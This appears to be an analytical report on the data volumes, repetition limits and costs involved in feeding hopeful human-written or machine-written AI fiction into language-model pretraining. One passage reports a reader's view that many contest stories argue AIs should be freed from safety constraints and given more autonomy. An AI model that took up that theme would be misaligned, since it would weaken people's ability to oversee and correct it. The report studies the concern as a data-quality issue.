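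The harm from repeating text also depends on the model's size and design. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated text than ordinary models do. It also suggests that adding unrepeated text on a similar subject may reduce the damage. For hopeful AI fiction, that text could be other science fiction, provided the developer approves of how it portrays AI.

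Repeating a small collection probably stops helping sooner than repeating a large one. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) compared collections of 200 million to 2 billion tokens, each repeated for 100 passes, and found that each pass over the larger ones helped more. Even the smallest was three times the size of the mass drive and 300 times the size of the contest, so the figure of 16 may be too high for both.

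Anthropic gave the model the 14-million-token dose of stories in a separate stage, without ordinary text mixed in. Under those conditions, 21 passes over 100 stories might lead to overfitting much sooner than they would in a mixture. A developer could add ordinary text, as Geodesic did in its extra stage, where documents made up half the total. Repetition may also do less harm late in training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that when developers fine-tune a model on long worked solutions, more passes over a small set can beat a larger set. But worked solutions have right answers, and it isn't obvious that short stories would behave the same way.

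Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages by quality and tested whether it was better to repeat the best few or to include more pages and repeat them less. After 30 billion tokens of training, the model that drew on roughly the top 10% of pages had a loss of 2.33, while the one limited to the top 1% had a loss of 2.80. By analogy, a developer with 100 decent stories should use all of them rather than repeat only the three contest winners.

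Repeating a story is also different from repeating its lesson. If 2,000 writers each describe an AI that admits a mistake, the model trains on that idea 2,000 times in different texts. These limits don't apply to repeated lessons unless the stories are so alike that the model learns little from each new one.

### Harm to the rest of the model

Heavy repetition can also harm a model's other abilities. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models at Anthropic on text that was 90% new and 10% repeated. When the repeated portion was a tiny sample shown 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

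The damage was worst at a moderate number of passes. The researchers suspect that a model can just about memorise a medium-sized sample if it appears often enough, and that this uses up much of the model's capacity. A very small sample takes little capacity to memorise, and a large sample shown only a few times is not worth memorising.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with more modern models and up to 20,000 passes, and found the same pattern. At its worst, repetition wasted about a third of the computing power used to train the largest model, which had 344 million parameters. The most harmful number of passes fell from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 for the largest.

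Their fitted trend is

most harmful number of passes ≈ 23.1 billion ÷ (number of parameters)^0.96

For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the size of Geodesic's, this gives about 8 passes, almost exactly the number the mass drive would need in midtraining. That is a concern, but the model is twenty times larger than any in the study, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against relying on the trend as an exact guide for very large models. Repeated text also made up 10% of their training data, compared with 1% for the drive. Hernandez and colleagues tried smaller shares. At 3%, the worst damage to performance on general text was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most 15%, but on a test of copying a repeated passage it was equivalent to making the model three times smaller. At 1% the damage should be smaller still, though a careful developer would want to check.

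By the same reasoning, 225,000 passes over the contest's 100 stories might do little harm. A large model would probably memorise the stories early on and gain nothing from the remaining passes, so the developer would have used 1% of a pretraining run to teach the model to recite them.

Chai and Xiong found that showing a model the same block of text several times in a row gave much worse results than spreading the passes through training, even when the totals were the same. Repeating a few texts heavily was also worse than repeating many texts a little.

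### How developers weight the sources they choose

Developers have long repeated sources they consider valuable, but only a few times. The table gives rates from six documents:

- *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3
- *The Pile* (2021), which describes a public training dataset
- *LLaMA* (2023), on Meta's first models of that name
- Bellagente, Tow and colleagues (2024), in *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report*, on a small model from Stability AI
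- *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), on a dataset of openly licensed text and the models trained on it
- *Olmo 3*

| Document | Source of text | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | A collection of internet books | 1.9 |
| *The Pile* | English Wikipedia | 3 |
| *The Pile* | Project Gutenberg books | 2.5 |
| *LLaMA* | Wikipedia | 2.45 |
| *LLaMA* | Books | 2.23 |
| Bellagente and colleagues | Wikipedia | 3 |
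| Bellagente and colleagues | Fan fiction | 4 |
| Bellagente and colleagues | BookCorpusOpen, a collection of books | 6 |
| *The Common Pile v0.1* | Open-access books, final stage only | 2 |
| *Olmo 3* | Highest-rated web pages | Up to 7 |
| *Olmo 3* | Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.7 |

No repetition rate in the table is above seven, which the Allen Institute set as its maximum after running tests. The institute also left out about a third of its Wikipedia and Wikibooks text, so even a respected source doesn't always get extra weight. Leading companies keep their rates private and may repeat some sources more often.

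The fan fiction is the closest precedent for hopeful AI fiction. Stability AI selected 50,000 amateur stories from fanfiction.net, the ones a simple language model predicted best. They came to about 900 million tokens, and Stability AI quadrupled their weight by training its own model on them four times. That collection was more than 13 times the size of the mass drive, but even after four passes it made up only 0.18% of the training text. All the model's books and fan fiction together made up about 1.5%, which took about 7 billion tokens of distinct text.

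A final training stage can include a much smaller source. The Common Pile's model finished training on 37.7 billion tokens, which included text from the Public Domain Review, an online magazine about old books and art. That text amounted to 7 megabytes, or a little under 2 million tokens, about as much as three example contests. The developers showed it to the model twice, so it made up 0.01% of the stage. Text from the mass drive, also shown twice, would have made up about 0.35%.

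The contest's stories would need 750 passes to make up 1% of a 50-billion-token training stage, more than 100 times the highest rate in the table. The mass drive's stories would need 7.5 passes to reach the same share, only slightly above the Allen Institute's maximum.

### Whether authors can raise the weight themselves

An author cannot tell a developer's software to show a model the same story seven times. Posting the story in many places comes closest, but developers normally remove the duplicates. The Allen Institute removed copies so that it could choose for itself which pages to repeat, based on topic and quality scores.

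At least one team has rewarded copies, though. The developers of the 70-billion-parameter open model described in *K2-V2* (2025) also kept one version of each document, but then gave it extra weight according to how many copies they had found:

| Copies found | Weight |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| Up to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

They treat the number of years a page stays online as a sign of quality, since each new crawl adds another copy. Stories on a contest site that stayed up for several years could therefore get a weight of 3 or 5 without anyone trying to trick the system.

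Deliberately copying the stories would gain little more. To get the maximum weight for all 100 stories, the contest's organisers would have to post over 100,000 pages. The stories would then supply 6.7 million tokens, and 1% of a 15-trillion-token run would require 22,500 times as many. The K2 team also found that documents with thousands of copies were mostly disclaimers and standard terms and conditions. Another developer might reasonably treat the copied stories as spam.

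Publishing the stories as a single downloadable dataset is a better plan. Nearly all of Stability AI's sources, including the fan fiction, were public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. The writers still can't set the stories' weight in training, but they can make the dataset easy to use, for example by removing duplicates, labelling the stories clearly and stating that developers may train on them.

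### Which doses people could supply

The next table shows how many 5,000-word stories a developer would need at 4 passes, where repeated text is almost as useful as new text, and at 16, near the point where repetition stops helping. The calculation uses the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues to account for text becoming less useful as it is repeated, and assumes that the developer downloads all the stories.

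| Target dose | Example contest | Example mass drive | Stories needed at 4 passes | Stories needed at 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 billion | Far over the limit | Far over the limit | 6 million | 2.1 million |
| 5 billion | Far over the limit | Over the limit | 200,000 | 72,000 |
| 500 million | Far over the limit | Within it, at about 9.5 passes | 20,000 | 7,200 |
| 14 million | Slightly over the limit | No repetition needed | 560 | 200 |

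Upweighting is not a practical way to make human-written stories 1% of a commercial pretraining run. Even if every word that people wrote for NaNoWriMo in 2013 had been hopeful AI fiction, a developer would have to show it all to the model 40 times to reach that share.

A fixed dose of 5 billion tokens is closer to feasible, but it would still require 72,000 stories, the output of seven mass drives, and the developer would have to repeat each story at more than twice the highest documented rate in the table. A campaign on Archive of Our Own could in theory produce that many stories, which is about 3% of the site's new works in a year.

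One mass writing drive could supply the midtraining dose if a developer downloads the stories. If the developer relies on crawling, only 25 million tokens remain even at the best survival rate, and no amount of repetition would make them as effective as 500 million distinct tokens. For this dose, an agreement with one developer would help more than a large increase in writing.

The drive could supply the late dose even through a crawl, if enough of its text survived. If 37% survived, a developer would have more than enough without repeating anything. If only 1.5% survived, a million tokens would be left. The simple formula gives 14 passes over that text, but because repeats lose value, the developer would need about 31, which is too many.

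At four passes, which every study here suggests is fairly safe, the late dose takes about 560 stories. A single successful competition could collect that many, since the Vonnegut prize received 652 entries in 2026. If only a tenth to a half of the entries showed an AI behaving well, however, a contest would need between 1,100 and 5,600 entries. One contest the size of the Vonnegut prize would then fall short at four passes, but two would reach the dose at 16. Anthropic's 14 million tokens contained no repeated stories, though, and nobody has tested whether 560 stories shown four times would change a model's behaviour as much as 2,100 stories shown once.

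## What machine generation produces by comparison

The 560 stories that a developer would need for the late dose, at four passes, would cost about $50 to generate. In *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), five language models wrote 51,336 short stories. The paper puts the cost of the stories and a detailed analysis of them at $4,400, or about nine cents per story. At prices like that, the amount of text is less of a concern than how much the stories differ from each other and whether a model learns as much from them as it would from stories by people.

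### How Hyperstition made its stories

Silverbook's project, Hyperstition AI, produced the two collections of fiction that Geodesic used in its experiments. A hyperstition is a fiction that helps bring about what it describes.

The first collection has about 5,000 novels, most with borrowed plots. Aaron Silverbook gave the models outlines because, he explained, they were bad at keeping track of the storylines they had opened and at stopping at the right point. For about 2,000 novels, he asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT to summarise popular public-domain works from beginning to end. The summaries were sometimes confused, so he took the next 3,000 plots from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries from Wikipedia. To each outline he added three random entries from TV Tropes, a website that catalogues storytelling conventions. The models worked these into a retelling that included a loyal AI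 companion.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten sent in about 200 plot ideas. Some were good, but most did not describe the events in enough detail to guide a model through a whole novel.

When the first 500 novels were ready, Silverbook reported that the team had given the models many pages of writing advice and samples of its own fiction, switched models partway through a book to use their different strengths, and run editing passes for consistency. The results were still weak at novel length. The models dropped plot threads, confused characters' names and could use the same stock phrase a dozen times in one book.

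For the second collection, the team generated about 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, all about the special being with the invented name. Each prompt combined a setting (such as ancient Egypt, Song dynasty China or the Great Depression) with a form (such as a folk tale or a journal entry) and a role for the being. It also included some random words, a trope and three principles from Anthropic's constitution. Some principles were hard to turn into stories. For example, the obvious villain in a story about preventing the end of the world is someone who wants to end it, and the team avoided such villains only some of the time.

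Silverbook suspected afterwards that the stories were too repetitive for people to enjoy and not repetitive enough to train a model well.

### How the volumes compare

The table converts the Hyperstition collections and some larger sets of machine-written text into example contests and example mass drives.

| Machine-written text | Tokens | Example contests | Example mass drives |
|---|---|---|---|
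| Stories about the special being | 345.6 million | 520 | 5 |
| Rewritten novels | 880.8 million | 1,300 | 13 |
| Geodesic's short documents | 11 billion | 16,500 | 165 |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | 730,000 | 7,300 |
| Synthetic text for Trinity Large | 8 trillion | 12 million | 120,000 |

The first row uses Geodesic's count, which is lower than Silverbook's. Only about half of the 11 billion tokens in the third row come from documents in which the AI behaves well, because Tice and colleagues generated nearly as many in which it takes the harmful action. The good half equals the output of about 8,300 contests. The researchers used six models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two open 32-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute, and did not need the most expensive ones.

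The last two rows are among the largest publicly described synthetic pretraining sets. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, released FinePhrase, a set of web pages that a language model rewrote in more useful formats. It is about four times the size of Archive of Our Own, if works there average 5,000 words. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion tokens that DatologyAI generated for a single family of training mixes. About 6.5 trillion are rewritten web text, and most of the rest is code and text in other languages. At their 2013 pace, NaNoWriMo participants would need more than 2,000 years to write 8 trillion tokens.

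Hardly any of this text is likely to be hopeful AI fiction. The developers wanted models that know more and reason better, so they had their generators turn web pages into formats such as questions and answers. The totals show how much text a company can produce if it wants to. Even Geodesic's good documents are small by that standard, at less than 0.1% of the synthetic text for Trinity Large.

### What it costs

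In his grant proposal, Silverbook claimed that about $7,000 would double the amount of hopeful AI fiction on the internet. He had guessed that 300 million words of it existed, or 3,000 books of 100,000 words each. That is about $2.33 per book, consistent with the "few dollars" he said a book cost to generate.

The *StoryScope* figures give a more recent price. The stories in that study, including the human ones, averaged 4,753 words, so the machine-written ones come to about 244 million words:

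- $4,400 ÷ 244 million words ≈ $1.80 per 100,000 words, or $13.50 per million tokens
- 300 million words × $1.80 per 100,000 ≈ $5,400

The claim about cost therefore holds up if his guess about the existing stock is right. If hopeful stories make up 30% of the middle estimate of AI fiction, they total only 93 million words, and doubling that would cost about $1,700. With the high estimate, it would cost about $10,300. These prices are for a single draft, and Silverbook's editing passes would add to them.

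The total cost of the two Hyperstition collections is not public. Silverbook called the $5,000 grant "a useful drop in the bucket" towards generating about a billion tokens, so it covered only part of the cost. Geodesic's counts for the collections add up to about 920 million words, which would cost about $21,000 at his original rate. The grant would have paid for roughly a quarter of that.

The novels alone contain about 660 million words, more than twice his estimate of all the hopeful AI fiction that existed before. It is less clear whether he doubled the amount "on the internet", because he released them as a compressed archive on Hugging Face, and a crawler that collects ordinary web pages would probably not unpack it. Geodesic could use the novels because the researchers knew about them and obtained them directly.

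Human writing costs far more. AI Fables offered $3,000 in prizes for at most 240,000 words, or at least $62.50 per 5,000 words, which is about 700 times the price of a machine-written story. Generating 150 billion tokens by machine, enough to make up 1% of a medium-sized pretraining run, would cost about $2 million, which a large AI company could easily afford but is more than any writing contest's budget.

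### How much of it is distinct

Five thousand novels are less valuable than their word count suggests if they repeat the same few stories. Duplicate filters won't catch this repetition, because two novels can tell the same story in entirely different sentences.

Russell and colleagues looked for sameness in plot and character. They took 10,272 short stories by human authors from published anthologies and had a model work out the premise of each. Five other models then each wrote a story from every premise. A language model described each story by 304 features, such as how often the narrative jumps in time.

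The machine-written stories were more alike than the human ones. About 79% had no subplots, compared with 57% of human stories. Narrators explained the theme outright 77% of the time in machine-written stories and 52% of the time in human ones. When the researchers ranked the six versions of each premise by how unusual they were, the human version ranked as the most unusual 58% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Different models also made similar choices, so switching between models, as Silverbook did, probably adds less variety than one might expect.

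The human stories were moderately more varied than the machine stories. On the researchers' measure of spread, they lay on average 22% further from their own centre than each model's stories did from theirs. The 51,336 machine stories were still far from identical. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers chose features that distinguished the sources from each other in a sample of the stories.

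Some of these habits could be useful in training. A protagonist's choice settled the plot in 69% of the machine-written stories and 46% of the human ones, and a hopeful story is supposed to show an AI making a good choice. A narrator who spells out the moral also makes the lesson harder to miss. Protagonists were morally ambivalent in 59% of the human stories and 38% of the machine-written ones. Ambivalence usually makes for better fiction, but it may teach a model less clearly how an AI should behave.

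*Generative AI mode collapse* traces the lack of variety mainly to post-training. If that is right, a base model should write more varied stories than a chatbot. Anthropic used a base model to write its 14 million tokens of stories, though Kutasov and colleagues did not compare those stories with a chatbot's.

### A contest for machines

Hyperstition also ran a contest in 2026, called Unslop, to see how good machine-written fiction could get. Entrants designed a system of prompts and let it write the story. *Machining Friction*, by the semifinalist rhorst, quotes the organisers' rules, which limited stories to under 10,000 words and banned editing after generation. After rejecting a hundred applicants in the first round, the organisers offered to buy each semifinalist a subscription to an AI model.

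The *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* lists 18 files from finalists and semifinalists. Even if every file were a 10,000-word story, they would total 240,000 tokens, about a third of the example contest's output. Machines lost their advantage in volume once people had to design a system for each story and judges had to read the results.

Opinions of the stories were lukewarm. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, whose author had only started reading them, describes them as "not slop" but not especially good either, and adds that the same is true of much human fiction. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who published an analysis of the results, thought the best stories could be worth rereading after careful editing.

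Gwern also noticed, more importantly for training, that many of the stories could be read as allegories about chatbots, though they looked varied and included urban horror, martial arts comedy and fairy tales. According to the passages quoted in Hacker News' *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, they typically focused on how powerless AIs are and why people should give them more autonomy. In "The Tallyman", for instance, a supernatural debt collector seems to regret what its rules force it to do but cannot show mercy. Gwern read this as an argument for loosening the constraints on AIs. One commenter who had just read the story found no such message, and another agreed that the creature resembled an AI but found no moral either.

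This is one reader's interpretation of a small number of stories. If Gwern is right, a developer who generates thousands of stories about kind AIs might also be training the model on a complaint about safety rules, a theme that most of the contest's judges did not notice while reading. Someone would have to check a large collection for recurring themes as well as for whether the AI behaves well. This would add to the cost, because reading 5,000 novels carefully would cost more than nine cents each.

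### How synthetic text performs in pretraining

Machine-written text can be better for training than ordinary web text, but it isn't always. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. The best collection of filtered web text scored 13.8, while four existing synthetic collections scored between 10.0 and 13.5.

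The researchers then tried their own ways of rewriting web pages. Turning a page into a mathematical word problem with a worked solution raised the average to 15.3, and tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers also beat the web text. The instructions to the generator mattered most, and a generator with 1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion. The researchers also concluded that variety in the output was more important than consistent formatting.

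These findings support varying the prompts before paying for a bigger model. But rewriting a web page as a table is much easier than inventing a story, so a 1-billion-parameter model would probably not be good enough for fiction. The tests measured knowledge and skills. Greater variety might help a model behave well in unfamiliar situations, but neither Niklaus and colleagues nor Russell and colleagues tested that.

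### Human stories as seeds

In a mixed approach, people would write a small number of varied stories. A language model would then rewrite each one many times to produce more text, perhaps by changing the setting or telling it from another character's point of view.

The volume depends on both the number of rewrites and their length. If a model rewrites each of the example contest's 100 stories 200 times at full length, it produces 20,000 stories, or 133 million tokens. If each rewrite is instead a scene of about 500 words, the total is about 13 million tokens.

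| Seed stories | Rewrites of each | Words per rewrite | Tokens | Cost at $13.50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 500 | 13 million | $180 |
| 100 | 20 | 5,000 | 13 million | $180 |
| 100 | 200 | 5,000 | 133 million | $1,800 |

The first two rows nearly match the 14 million tokens of stories that Anthropic used, and the third is twice the output of the mass drive. The costs cover output at the *StoryScope* rate but not the model's reading of the original story each time, which could add significantly to the cost when the rewrite is much shorter than the original.

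However, 200 versions of one story are less useful for training than 200 different stories. The best evidence on this comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They started with 164,000 web documents, about 200 million tokens, and had a model rewrite each one up to 32 times. They trained a small model on the originals and the rewrites, and measured how well it predicted other web text.

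Adding more rewrites helped until the gains levelled off at around 32. At that point, the rewrites helped as much as having 1.48 times as many original documents. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this figure to 1.64. Another method, which split each document into pieces and inserted a machine-written explanation before each new piece, raised it to 1.80.

For the contest, a factor of 1.48 to 1.80 would make 100 stories as useful as 148 to 180. Kim and colleagues' baseline already included repeating the original text, so this gain comes on top of the gain from repetition. Repetition alone can make the contest's text worth at most about 10.7 million fresh tokens, according to Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. Rewriting would raise that limit to between 16 and 19 million, just above Anthropic's dose. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with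 different set-ups, neither of which used fiction.

A newer method may do better. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that rewriting text in a way that adapts to the model in training was worth 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition. If that held for stories, the limit for the contest would be about 55 million tokens, still well short of the 133 million in the table. The nominal token count therefore overstates the value of the rewrites on either result.

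### Whether the human part helps

There is decent evidence that starting from existing text works better than starting from nothing, at least for teaching models knowledge and skills. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that rewriting web pages costs less and gives better coverage and more variety than asking a large model to write from scratch.

The case is weaker for fiction. The premises in *StoryScope* all came from human stories, yet the machine-written versions resembled each other more than the human ones did. A premise apparently isn't enough to preserve what made the original unusual. Silverbook had a similar experience with his readers' plot ideas, and the novels he based on existing plots showed no clear benefit in Geodesic's tests. A complete story contains much more than a premise, including dialogue and the order of events, so a model that rewrites one closely might keep more of its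 character, though closer rewrites also add less variety.

Another approach is to change the generator. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn a prompt into a plan and then into the text of a novel, using about 6,000 public-domain books as examples. They report that it beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations of writing quality. They work for the company that built the model, and better prose is not necessarily better training text. Still, the result suggests that training a model on the full text of human-written books can improve the fiction it produces.

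Geodesic's short documents come closest to a successful example of the mixed route. They were generated from test questions based on human writing about AI safety, with thousands of documents for each question. Their success shows that heavy reuse of a limited set of situations can work, but the set had far more than 100 situations, and the questions were machine-written. The experiment also didn't compare these documents with ones generated without any human source, so it can't show whether the human texts contributed anything.

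People have started to use lighter versions of the same idea. On the website *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve*, visitors describe a scenario in which an AI helps animals, digital minds or other beings that might have feelings. The site then generates an essay or story and publishes it on the open web to influence training data. Under the site's instructions, visitors should describe a specific situation in which the AI weighs competing interests, and should not mention training data in the piece. This is sensible advice given how much better Geodesic's short, direct documents did than its novels. But visitors contribute only a description, so the results may be as alike as the *StoryScope* stories. The page does not show how many pieces the site has published.

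*Selected Stories*, from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures, contains the six prizewinning stories from a related competition, Hyperstition for Good, packaged as a dataset for developers to use in fine-tuning and alignment research. Assuming 5,000 words each, the six stories would total about 40,000 tokens. Users have to accept conditions before they can download the files, which would stop most crawlers but not an interested developer. The stories could serve as seeds for machine generation if the dataset's terms allow rewriting.

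Nobody seems to have tested whether human stories make better seeds for this purpose than machine-written ones. A researcher could generate 13 million tokens from 100 human stories and another 13 million from 100 machine-written stories on the same themes, train a copy of one model on each set, and compare how the copies behave. At the *StoryScope* rate, all the text would cost less than $400, not counting the human stories. Kim and colleagues' results suggest limiting each story to about 32 rewrites. At 5,000 words per rewrite, that would give 21 million tokens per set, and both sets together would still cost less than $600.
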